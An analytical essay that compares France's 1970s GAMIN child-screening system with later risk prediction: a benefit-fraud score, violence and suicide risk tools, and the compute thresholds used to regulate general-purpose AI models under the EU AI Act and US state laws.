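Opposition broke out in roughly a third of the départements that used GAMIN. It began at the end of 1974 in Paris and neighbouring Val-de-Marne, where almost all the social workers decided not to answer the sheets. Their professional association, ANAS, declared that GAMIN violated the ethics of social work. In 1976 social workers in the CFDT, one of the big trade-union confederations, published a pamphlet, *GAMIN… à risques !*, which spread the campaign to Lyon, Nantes and elsewhere. The councils of Loire-Atlantique, Morbihan and Haute-Garonne refused to pay for the system between January 1979 and June 1980.

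Hoffsaes is sceptical of some of this. She sees the refusal primarily as social workers defending their profession, because the sheets told them what to do and required them to give information to doctors, who would then control it. The nurses who specialised in young children worked under the PMI doctors and did not join in. Most parents did not join in either, although the campaigners said they were fighting for them. The ministry produced no leaflet for parents until 1978, and that leaflet was meant more to make them like the system than to explain it.

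The ministry adapted GAMIN without negotiating. When the pamphlet made the name notorious, officials renamed the system "automated processing of health certificates". When doctors attacked the criteria as too rigid, the ministry let each département choose its own, and the local lists were remarkably similar to the original. The ministry also made the chief PMI doctor responsible for the file and allowed him to refuse his superiors' requests for medical information. Hoffsaes thought these concessions clever, but they did not address whether such criteria should exist.

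### What the data-protection authority objected to

The ministry asked the CNIL for an opinion in August 1980. The commission consulted the ministry, the professional bodies of doctors and midwives, and several unions. Hoffsaes notes that the commission did not hear the PMI doctors who liked GAMIN, because the ministry never asked them to speak. On 16 June 1981 the commission gave an unfavourable opinion.

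In a note to his essay, Castel says that the commission, CNIL, objected only to breaches of confidentiality. Hoffsaes correctly reports that it also objected to the uncertain modelling and the questionable determinism behind the selection. These objections appear in the full decision, which CNIL printed in its report.

Confidentiality troubled the commission least. It noted that only people bound by professional secrecy would receive the data, that the ministry would anonymize the records when a child turned six, and that nobody would link them systematically to other computer files. It then said it needed to go further and examine the system's logic.

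The commission found uncertainties in the modelling that a PMI doctor might not correct when reviewing each case later. Staff who trusted the procedure too much would neglect children the computer had not selected, some of whom might need help. Priorities for care would then rest on what the commission called "un déterminisme contestable". It added that doctors disagreed on the criteria, some of which recorded facts while others depended on the examining doctor's opinion. The commission had "une réserve de principe", an objection of principle, to using a computer to preselect children for medical or social supervision. It concluded that GAMIN, in its main purpose, was either contestable or useless or unused.

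The commission did find that the system complied with one article of the 1978 law, which prohibited basing certain decisions about people solely on an automated profile. It accepted that a priority sheet could count as a profile, but found that PMI doctors had other information and did not decide on the sheet alone. It still rejected the selection that took place before the doctors' decisions.

Castel's mistake matters because his note makes it seem that the commission missed what he thought was new. The commission had condemned automatic preselection two years before his essay appeared, for reasons close to his own. It had also recognized the danger to children the computer did not select, which Castel does not discuss. Politics may have contributed to the decision. Hoffsaes points out that the commission issued its opinion immediately after the left won power, and that people doubted its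 independence because it had not dared to confront the interior ministry over identity cards. She nevertheless thought the decision inevitable.

### What remained of GAMIN

The commission let the ministry keep using the certificates for anonymous statistics, which could help the PMI plan its services and help researchers study the causes of disability. It allowed a year to change the rest. According to CNIL's *4ème rapport d'activité* (1984), the départements stopped printing priority sheets in June 1982, the commission required them to destroy the existing ones, and it approved a new system on 15 March 1983.

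The new system kept two unlinked files, one with administrative details and the child's name, and the other with medical and social facts but no names. The ministry could also try out a coded key in ten départements for three years, so that researchers could follow children's health from birth to the age of two. With the key, staff could find a child's medical record from the child's identity, but could not identify a child from a record. The automatic alert that Castel described was gone by the time his essay came out in 1983.

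Meurthe-et-Moselle kept its own version of the system, called SAGE, which it had run since 1974. A centre there printed a sheet for every child and compared it with a grid drawn up by the PMI doctor to reveal anomalies or deficiencies. The commission approved SAGE in July 1983, partly because the doctor, not the computer, decided what to do next. This hardly distinguished SAGE from GAMIN, since the commission had accepted in 1981 that doctors made the decisions under GAMIN too. SAGE did keep its administrative and medical files separate, as the new national system would. The commission had stopped a fairly narrow practice, the use of a computer to draw up the list of priority children.

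### The family-benefits score

The offices that once collected half of each health certificate now use a risk score. Since the 2010s, their national agency, the Cnaf (Caisse nationale des allocations familiales), has scored benefit recipients every month to help choose whose files to inspect. In October 2024, the French digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net and fourteen other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the practice. Their brief, *Requête introductive d'instance*, explains how the score works. It presents one side's case, although much of its technical description relies on the agency's own documents.

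By this account, inspectors examine 10,500 randomly chosen files each year. To build the model it designed in 2018, the agency separated the files with an overpayment of at least €600 over six months from the others. It then tested 4,360 variables to see which distinguished the two groups, and kept 41. These concern family, work, income, housing and the history of the file. The agency combines them by logistic regression, a standard statistical method that has the form

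ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₄₁x₄₁

Here p is the estimated probability of a large overpayment, each x is a fact about the recipient, and each b is a weight estimated from the inspected files. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. For example, if the weight of a yes-or-no fact doubles the odds, someone with a 10 per cent probability without that fact (odds of 1 to 9) has a probability of about 18 per cent with it (odds of 2 to 9).

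This is still predetection, but the score has a much better basis than GAMIN's criteria had. The agency derives its weights from what inspectors found in files they picked at random. Some of those files belong to people the score would not flag, so the agency can estimate how many overpayments the score misses. Because an overpayment either already exists or doesn't, an inspector can also usually find out whether a suspicion was right, which nobody could do for a disability that a child might develop later.

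The score could be accurate and still be unfair. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) lists low income, unemployment and receipt of minimum-income or disability benefits among the factors that raise it. These factors may predict overpayments quite well, if only because benefits that depend on changing circumstances are easy to get wrong. But an agency that follows the prediction will still inspect poor people, including the many whose files are in order, more often than others.

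Cnaf (2026) describes the score as a decision aid for inspectors, who also select files because of inconsistencies or reports from other bodies. Members of its ethics committee asked why the model looks only for overpayments when errors can go either way. According to the minutes published by Cnaf (2025), the agency answered that 90 per cent of underpayments are corrected over time, compared with 40 per cent of overpayments. It added that an inspection covers the whole file and can end with money owed to the recipient. But a working group of the committee warned, in notes also published by Cnaf (2025), that the agency will find it hard to avoid a debate about choosing files at random instead.

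The two sides also disagree about discrimination. La Quadrature du Net says that an internal Cnaf study acknowledged discriminatory effects, and that France's ombudsperson, the Défenseur des droits, confirmed the discrimination in an opinion to the court. The committee's minutes cite a comparison of two versions of the model as evidence that it does not directly discriminate against certain groups. But the claimants rely mainly on indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group, so both sides could be right.

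By January 2026 there were 25 claimants, including ANAS, which had opposed GAMIN half a century earlier and had been part of this challenge from the start. That month the agency introduced a new model and published its source code. But the challenge had begun under the 2018 model, and La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that it had asked for the 2018 model's code on 28 January and was still waiting for a reply. The Conseil d'État had not yet ruled, and the claimants expected a public hearing in the spring.

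## Do risk factors predict harm better than judging the individual?

Nobody published a count of how often GAMIN was right. Violence researchers have kept such counts for decades, both for doctors' judgements and for risk factors. The best-known early count was unplanned, and followed a court ruling that forced New York to move almost a thousand supposedly dangerous patients into ordinary hospitals.

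### The Baxstrom patients

Johnnie Baxstrom went to prison in New York for assault in 1958. In 1961 the authorities judged him mentally ill and moved him to Dannemora, a hospital the prison service ran for convicts (Steadman, *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*, 1973). His sentence expired that December, but they kept him there because state psychiatrists said he was too dangerous for a civil hospital. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966) the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him the equal protection of the law by giving him neither the jury trial available to other people facing commitment nor a proper review of whether he was dangerous.

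The state then moved 967 patients from Dannemora and a similar hospital, Matteawan, to 18 civil hospitals, which expected trouble. The psychiatrist Jonas Rappeport recalls in *A Response to "Implications from the Baxstrom Experience"* that the civil hospitals set up secure wards and offered their staff judo training. They hardly needed either. After a year, they had released more than 200 of the patients and certified only seven as too dangerous for a civil hospital, according to *Operation Baxstrom After One Year*.

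Steadman, who worked for the state's mental hygiene department, followed the patients through hospital and police records for about four years. He took a random sample of 199 men and added all 47 women. Twenty per cent of the 246 had some record of assault during that time, in hospital or outside. The hospitals released 121 of them, who spent an average of 28.5 months in the community. Police arrested 21 (17 per cent), and courts convicted nine of any offence. Of all 967 patients, only 26 went back to a hospital for the criminally insane.

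If "dangerous" means likely to assault someone within four years, about four in five of these patients were false positives. Confinement would normally have hidden these errors, but the court order exposed hundreds of them at once.

Rappeport accepted that the doctors had been wrong about these patients in 1966 but doubted that they had been wrong from the start. He wrote that all the patients had been violent at some time and had since spent an average of fourteen years in secure hospitals. They had grown older, and older people commit less violence. Anyone who had endured such a place would also try hard not to return. The predictions may have been out of date. This is a reasonable defence of the original diagnoses, but it makes the hospitals look worse, because they had kept acting on old judgements without checking them.

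Some evidence also suggests that the doctors could tell more dangerous patients from less dangerous ones. In the two years before the ruling, psychiatrists had approved 359 other patients for transfer from the same hospitals. Steadman found that 6 per cent of these had a record of assault afterwards, compared with 20 per cent of the Baxstrom patients. But the approved men were ten years older on average, so the doctors may have done little more than select older patients.

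The Baxstrom figures soon became standard evidence that psychiatrists cannot predict violence. In 1981 the psychologist John Monahan reviewed the five studies then available and estimated that clinicians' predictions of violence were right one time in three at best. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, point out that many of these early studies treated administrative decisions, such as whether to release someone, as if they were predictions. The Baxstrom figures have the same weakness. Keeping a patient at Dannemora implied that he was dangerous, but habit and caution may have kept him there as much as any doctor's forecast.

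### Experts against fixed rules

To find out whether risk factors predict better, researchers have to give both methods the same task. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected 20 such comparisons of clinical judgement and actuarial prediction. In clinical judgement, a professional who has examined the case weighs the facts in his or her head. Actuarial prediction combines facts by a fixed rule based on what happened to earlier cases, and Meehl wrote that a clerk could do it once someone had gathered the facts. The rule did at least about as well as the clinician in all but one study.

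Later, much larger reviews supported him. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, drew on 136 studies of many kinds of prediction and found that rules almost always predicted as well as human judgment or better. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled the results of many studies of health and behaviour in a meta-analysis and found that rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Rules did substantially better in between 33 and 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and most of the rest were close to ties.

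These studies compare ways of combining information, not ways of obtaining it. A formula can use facts from a long interview, and a clinician can form an opinion from a file without meeting the patient. The results show that experts tend to weigh facts less consistently than a formula does, not that examining people is pointless. Castel treated the file and the loss of the personal encounter as parts of one change, but a service could keep the encounter and still use a formula to combine the facts.

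The evidence on violence in particular used to be weaker than commonly believed. In 2021, Viljoen and colleagues found nine systematic reviews, all of which favoured structured assessment over unaided judgement, but none had directly compared an actual risk-assessment tool with it. Two-thirds of the 46 underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89 per cent had serious flaws.

The same group then did the missing review, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025). It pooled 31 studies that directly compared the tools with unaided judgement, covering 45,673 risk judgements. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, and this held across populations and after the researchers allowed for bias in the studies.

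One reason may be that clinicians, such as psychiatrists in secure hospitals, seldom learn whether their predictions were right. In a 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, untrained people read short descriptions of defendants and predicted reoffending about as accurately as a commercial risk tool, but they were told after each answer whether they had been right. Lin and colleagues ran a similar study in 2020 and withheld this feedback from some participants. The tools clearly did better than those participants.

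### How good the tools are

A tool can predict harm better than a doctor and still predict it poorly. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) examines how accurate the common tools are in absolute terms. It covers 73 samples, with 24,847 people in 13 countries. In each sample, assessors had used one of nine tools and researchers had then recorded who offended, over about four years on average. Fazel and colleagues obtained much of the data directly from the original investigators, who had not published it in a usable form.

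Assessors using the tools designed to predict violence had rated 92 per cent of the people who later became violent as moderate or high risk, but they had also given one of those ratings to 64 per cent of the people who did not become violent. In the typical sample, 41 per cent of those rated moderate or high risk went on to commit violence, and 91 per cent of those rated low risk did not.

These percentages should be compared with the overall rate of violence, which was about 32 per cent in the typical sample. A moderate or high rating raised the estimate only modestly, from roughly one in three to two in five, while a low rating reduced it to about one in eleven. The tools were much more useful for identifying people who were unlikely to become violent, and Fazel and colleagues suggest using them for that purpose. They conclude that nobody should decide on detention or release from a score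 alone.

They also found that purely actuarial tools did no better than tools for "structured professional judgement", in which an assessor must consider a fixed list of risk factors but decides the final rating. This matters for Castel's argument because it suggests that much of the gain comes from making experts consider the right factors systematically, and that removing the expert adds nothing further.

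Risk assessment tools do no better in more recent evidence. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools, covering 10,460 people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who became violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The pooled AUCs for violent reoffending ran from 0.64 to 0.72, close to the median of 0.72 that Fazel and colleagues had found a decade earlier. Scores that doctors use to predict heart disease do about as well or somewhat better, but they are not used to detain people.

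Ogonah and colleagues judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias. Only one study had checked calibration, that is, whether about 20 per cent of the people given a 20 per cent risk become violent. A tool can rank people fairly well and still get the size of the risk badly wrong, which matters because a court needs to know how large the risk is when it considers detaining someone.

### Why rare outcomes defeat good factors

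Suppose that 50 people in a population of 1,000 will commit serious violence. A test correctly flags 80 per cent of them and clears 80 per cent of the others, which makes it more accurate than most of the tools above.

| | Will be violent | Will not be violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The test flags 230 people, and only 40 of them, about 17 per cent, will be violent. The other 190 are false positives. They outnumber the true positives because there are so many more harmless people than violent ones that a fifth of the harmless group is larger than four-fifths of the violent group.

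The same result follows from a short formula:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of violent people flagged ÷ share of harmless people flagged)

Before the test, the odds that any one person will be violent are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, which gives 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 per cent. The factor of four measures how good the test is and does not depend on how common violence is. For a flag to be right more often than wrong in this population, the factor would have to exceed 19. A test that caught 80 per cent of the violent people could then wrongly flag only about 4 per cent of the rest, and no violence tool comes near that rate.

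The tools in the review by Fazel and colleagues looked better partly because violence was common in their samples. If they flagged the same shares of violent and harmless people in this population of 1,000, they would flag about 650 people, only 7 per cent of whom would become violent. The outcome was much rarer still in the populations that planners wanted to screen in Castel's day.

The New York researchers ran into this problem when they looked for factors that could have picked out the violent Baxstrom patients. Two factors worked well, being under 50 and having a more serious criminal record. Of 98 released patients, 14 had committed violence against someone, and 11 of those 14 had both factors. But so did 25 patients who had hurt nobody. Anyone who used the two factors to predict violence would have made 28 mistakes (the 25 harmless patients and the three violent ones who lacked at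 least one factor). Someone who predicted that nobody would be violent would have made only 14.

That does not make predicting "nobody" the better policy, because the two kinds of mistake are not equally harmful. If serious violence is nine times as bad as a needless confinement, the threshold for confining someone is a one-in-ten chance of violence. At 17 per cent, all 230 people in the example should be confined, including the 190 who would have done nothing. If violence is only four times as bad, the threshold rises to one in five and none of them should be. The statistics cannot settle which ratio is right, but they show how much depends on what happens to people who are flagged, since a 17 per cent chance of violence is a good reason to send a nurse but a very bad reason to confine someone at Dannemora for a decade.

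### From a group rate to one person

A group's rate of violence is some evidence about an individual member. Suppose that a tool places a man in a group of whom 41 per cent later commit violence. Some critics argue that this rate is no evidence about him, because he will either commit violence or not. Meehl answered this objection with the example of Russian roulette. Someone who had to play once would choose a revolver with one loaded chamber over one with five, even though the gun will either fire or not and the game will never be repeated.

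A more serious difficulty is that the man belongs to many groups. He may be 45 and have two convictions for assault, but have stopped drinking and moved in with his sister. Men of 45 have one rate of violence, men with two convictions have another, and too few men may fit the whole description for anyone to have measured a rate. The designers of a tool choose which of these groups counts, and they can't be sure from the data that they chose the one that matters most in his case.

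The rates also vary widely. Across 57 samples of people whom assessors had classed as high risk using common tools, the median rate of violence was 12.9 per cent a year, but in half of the samples it was below 6.5 per cent or above 19 per cent. "High risk" can thus mean something quite different from one hospital to the next. Fazel and colleagues conclude that the tools can sort people roughly into groups but cannot safely determine an individual's outlook.

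Examining someone can reveal facts that no rule includes. Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula would predict that he will go this week too, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict otherwise. Such cases exist, and defenders of clinical judgement often cite them, but clinicians seem to see exceptions too often. If they could reliably recognise the real ones, they would beat the formulas in comparisons, and they rarely do.

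Judging the individual also involves reasoning from groups. A psychiatrist who finds a patient dangerous relies on earlier patients who seemed similar, but may not remember them accurately or know what became of them. Castel made much the same point when he said that the old diagnoses concealed an estimate of probability. An actuarial tool at least makes the estimate explicit, so others can check it. But as *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* explains, the method is based only on statistical association and doesn't explain why a factor goes with violence. A patient who wants to know what to change may learn very little from the score.

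### Did criminal justice follow Castel?

In "The New Penology" (1992), Feeley and Simon made the most influential claim that criminal justice had turned from reforming offenders to managing groups. They saw this turn in the language of American officials, who talked less about guilt or diagnosis and more about probability. For example, managers could now present the return of many parolees to prison as a sign that supervision was working, when people had once taken it as a sign that parole was failing.

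Pratt connects this change with the loss of faith in clinicians in the early 1970s, to which the New York research contributed. He quotes a 1988 review by the psychologist John Duckitt that reads almost like a summary of Castel. Duckitt wrote that ten years earlier, experts had been trying to predict dangerousness, which they regarded as a real attribute of a person. They had since replaced it with the risk of violence, an explicitly statistical idea that refers to no such attribute. Computers also contributed to the change by making the calculations practical. In 1955 two researchers in England had found 60 factors linked to reoffending, but they could not afford to calculate the more than 1,200 correlations needed to work out how the factors overlapped.

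But Pratt also finds that the change was uneven. Parole boards and other administrators readily adopted actuarial methods, while the courts kept relying on law and clinical opinion. In *Barefoot v. Estelle*, decided in 1983, the year of Castel's French essay, the American Psychiatric Association told the US Supreme Court that psychiatrists should not testify about long-term dangerousness because they could not predict it reliably. The Court refused to exclude such testimony, saying, as Viljoen and colleagues relate, that a ban would be like asking it to "disinvent the wheel".

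The Criminal Justice Act 2003 combined the two approaches in England and Wales. It introduced imprisonment for public protection, which courts could impose from 2005. The judge set a minimum term, after which the prisoner stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from him. To pass the sentence, the judge had to find a significant risk that the offender would cause serious harm by committing further offences from a long statutory list. This was a judgement about whether a particular person was dangerous. But if an adult offender already had a conviction for any offence on the list, the Act required the judge to assume that the risk existed, unless that would be unreasonable.

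Parliament had thus turned one risk factor, a previous conviction, into a legal presumption of danger. People with violent records do commit more violence than others, but the list included offences of very different gravity, and most people with one such conviction will not go on to cause serious harm. Judges no longer had to find positive evidence of danger, and the offender had to rebut the presumption. Courts imposed the sentence on more than 8,000 people, far more often than the government had expected. Parliament removed the presumption in 2008, so that judges again had to assess the individual, and abolished the sentence in 2012. It did not release the people already serving the sentence, and some remained in prison many years after their minimum terms had ended.

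In this case lawmakers turned a risk factor into a rule, saw its effects and went back to individual judgement. Castel's essay does not anticipate such a reversal. The case also fits badly with Feeley and Simon's account, because the sentence was meant to last until the prisoner had changed, and prisoners often had to complete courses to persuade the Parole Board that they had changed.

Many psychologists who built the tools would dispute that account for a different reason. Velásquez (2014), in *El Origen del Paradigma de Riesgo*, compares two histories of risk assessment. One runs from Foucault through Castel to Feeley, Simon and Pratt, and treats the tools as techniques of control. The other comes from psychologists, many of them Canadian, who saw the tools as a way to rescue rehabilitation when politicians had lost interest in it. Assessors would identify an offender's risk factors, and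 the prison or probation service would then try to change those factors. On this view, risk assessment leads back to working with a particular person. Both histories can be accurate, because an official can use the same score to choose a treatment or to justify a longer sentence.

### The retreat from suicide scores

Suicide prevention has moved furthest from Castel's forecast. In many countries, mental health staff used to score patients on a scale, or class them as low, medium or high risk, and decide on care accordingly. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, told staff not to use such scales, categories or other risk tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. NHS England, which runs the health service there, followed in 2025 with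 the guidance *Staying safe from suicide*, which asks all mental health staff to give up risk prediction and work with each patient to understand and manage what threatens that patient's safety.

The reason is largely that the harm being predicted is rare. Large and colleagues, in *Meta-analysis of longitudinal cohort studies of suicide risk assessment among psychiatric patients*, pooled 37 studies in which researchers had classed patients by suicide risk and then recorded who died. The odds of suicide were 4.84 times as high among high-risk patients as among the rest, a strong association by the standards of psychiatry. Results varied widely between studies, and newer studies had done no better than older ones.

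Even an association that strong is a poor guide to which patients will die. Suppose that 1 per cent of lower-risk patients die by suicide during the follow-up. If the odds are 4.84 times as high for high-risk patients, just under 5 per cent of them die by suicide and about 95 in 100 do not. If 250 of 1,000 patients are classed as high-risk, roughly 12 of them will die, along with seven or eight of the 750 lower-risk patients. A clinic that keeps its best care for the high-risk group would therefore miss about four in ten of the patients who die.

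None of this shows that clinicians predict suicide better than scales do, and NICE does not assume that they do. Its ban on sorting patients into low, medium and high risk also applies when a psychiatrist sorts them by intuition. NICE recommends a full assessment of the person's needs, circumstances and reasons for self-harm, followed by a plan for staying safe. The professional meets the patient, as in the older psychiatry, but does not claim to detect a hidden danger. Castel's essay leaves out this possibility because both systems it describes depend on predicting who will come to harm or cause it.

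Services for violent offenders have not made the same move, and guidelines in several countries still recommend structured tools for them. The difference depends less on accuracy than on the decision being made. A suicidal patient can receive help whatever the forecast, and a low score mainly gives an overstretched clinic an excuse to refuse it. A parole board has to decide whether to release a prisoner, and it cannot do that without some view, however uncertain, of what the prisoner will do next.

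## Is a compute threshold a risk factor in Castel's sense?

Unlike a parole board, which has the prisoner in front of it, the legislators who wrote the EU's AI Act had to decide which general-purpose models to regulate before developers had trained most of them. They chose a compute threshold because a developer can work out from its plans how much compute a model will use.

### Working out the number

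The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer companies this formula as one method. A company can also multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached.

Two models from Meta's Llama 3 family, released in 2024, fall on either side of the EU's line. The larger has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

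6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold of 10^25. The smaller has 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a little under two-thirds of the threshold. Meta trained both models on almost the same amount of text, so the difference in compute comes from the number of parameters.

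The formula covers only the main training run, but the Act counts all the computing meant to improve a model before its release. This includes later fine-tuning and generating artificial training text. If a developer generates 100 samples of such text and trains on the best ten, the Commission's guidelines count the computing for all 100. The guidelines leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of an older model whose answers the developer uses to teach a new one.

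Companies are allowed an error of up to 30 per cent in their compute estimates. A developer that honestly expects to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore end up using 1.17 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold, although it must monitor the total and notify the Commission if that happens. The figure depends a good deal on the rules for counting compute, even though it looks like a physical measurement.

### What the EU Act does with it

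Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but did not change this threshold.

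The Act therefore treats compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says that any threshold should strongly predict a model's capabilities and the risk that goes with them. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology.

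Under Article 52, the provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity long in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate the training compute before the main training run starts. In the notice, the company gives the compute figure and explains how it reached that figure.

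A provider may argue in its notice that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. It might cite actual or forecast benchmark scores and details of the model's design and training data. The provider bears the burden of proof, and under the guidelines its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply, a much stronger safeguard than parents had under GAMIN.

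*Article 55* requires the provider to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Crossing the threshold thus leads to an examination, but the provider carries out most of it.

The Commission can also designate a systemic-risk model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it must take into account:

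- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on capability tests, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes once 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end-users

The annex gives these criteria no weights and no passing score. Violence researchers would recognise this as structured professional judgement. The Act therefore uses a fixed rule for most cases and expert judgement for those the rule misses. The rule will probably continue to decide most cases. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission prioritised reviewing the compute threshold and postponed work on the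 systemic-risk criteria.

### The American thresholds

The United States had a compute threshold first. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so the order's drafters evidently thought the kind of data mattered as well as the amount of computing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

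In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures. The governor signed it in December 2025, the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

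Meta's model with 405 billion parameters is therefore well above the EU's threshold and well below the threshold in both states. The laws also use compute differently. Under EU law, compute above the threshold is evidence that a model is among the most capable, and a provider can dispute that inference. In California, compute is part of the definition of a frontier model. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations meets it even if the model turns out to be useless, and the developer has nothing to rebut because the definition doesn't imply anything about how dangerous the model is.

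### GAMIN and the EU rule, stage by stage

GAMIN and the EU rule both start with a record and may end with someone taking a closer look.

| Stage | GAMIN | EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Doctors entered medical and social facts on three health certificates | The provider estimates its model's training compute |
| Criterion | A list of medical and social criteria, which each département could adapt | More than 10^25 FLOP, everywhere in the EU |
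| Alert | The computer printed a "priority child" sheet | The provider notifies the Commission |
| Inspection | The local service decided whether to visit, contact the family's doctor or do nothing | The provider must test the model, and the Commission may test it too |

AI companies report on their own products, whereas GAMIN relied mostly on doctors. But GAMIN also used families' own answers, which social workers checked only after an alert. The EU has a similar difficulty with companies that never send a notice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses how officials might find undeclared training runs, for example by protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. The Commission can designate a model it discovers this way and fine the provider.

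A GAMIN sheet only started an enquiry, and the French data-protection authority accepted that doctors did not decide on the sheet alone. In the EU, by contrast, a provider's extra duties begin when its model passes the compute threshold, whether or not an official has read the notice. One number is enough to trigger those duties, at least until the provider overturns the presumption. Relying on one number would be hard to defend if it described a child, but it is much easier to defend when it describes a company's product.

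Officials have barely begun inspecting models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. For now, officials are examining models largely through documents, as Castel would have expected.

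### Suspicion before there is a model

Castel described GAMIN as suspicion without symptoms, and the compute threshold goes further. GAMIN kept files on infants who had already been born, whereas a provider may have to notify the Commission of a model before it exists, when nobody can have observed anything about it.

The threshold also combines a model's size and the amount of its training text into one number, which hides both. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens needs about 10^25 FLOP, and so does a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens. The two will probably differ in ability and in what they cost to run, but they count the same toward the threshold, like two families that reach the same score for unrelated reasons. Annex XIII combines even more dissimilar factors, such as a model's design and its number of customers.

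Like Castel's planners, the EU's legislators began with the dangers they wanted to avoid. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", which seems to cover almost any large misfortune. The legislators worked back from these dangers to high capabilities, and from capabilities to compute. They acknowledge in Recital 111 that people may understand the full range of a model's abilities better once it is on the market and in use. They wanted the duties to begin earlier, so they could not make the duties depend on a full examination of the model.

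### Few models and known developers

Other features of the rule fit Castel's account badly. The rule depends mainly on one factor instead of a combination, but some of GAMIN's criteria also used a single entry, so this difference is not decisive.

The difference in scale matters more. GAMIN operated in places where most of France's young children lived. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The EU's threshold will catch more, since *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. Even so, an official could learn every developer's name in an afternoon and telephone them all. Castel thought it important that administrators could act on people they had never pictured, but AI developers have no comparable anonymity.

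The Commission mostly waits for companies to come forward, whereas predetection requires searching a population. Training a model of this size costs millions of dollars, so the rule selects rich companies that can afford lawyers, while GAMIN's social criteria, by Castel's account, picked out mothers in a weak position. Much of the unease his essay provokes comes from the weakness of the people on file, so there is less reason to feel it about AI companies.

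### A factor that is also an ingredient

Training compute helps to produce the capabilities that legislators want to detect. Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve, known as a scaling law, when developers increase compute, parameters and training data together. Practical abilities improve less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Early versions scored close to zero at arithmetic, and performance rose sharply only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress, but even then the additional compute helped to produce the ability.

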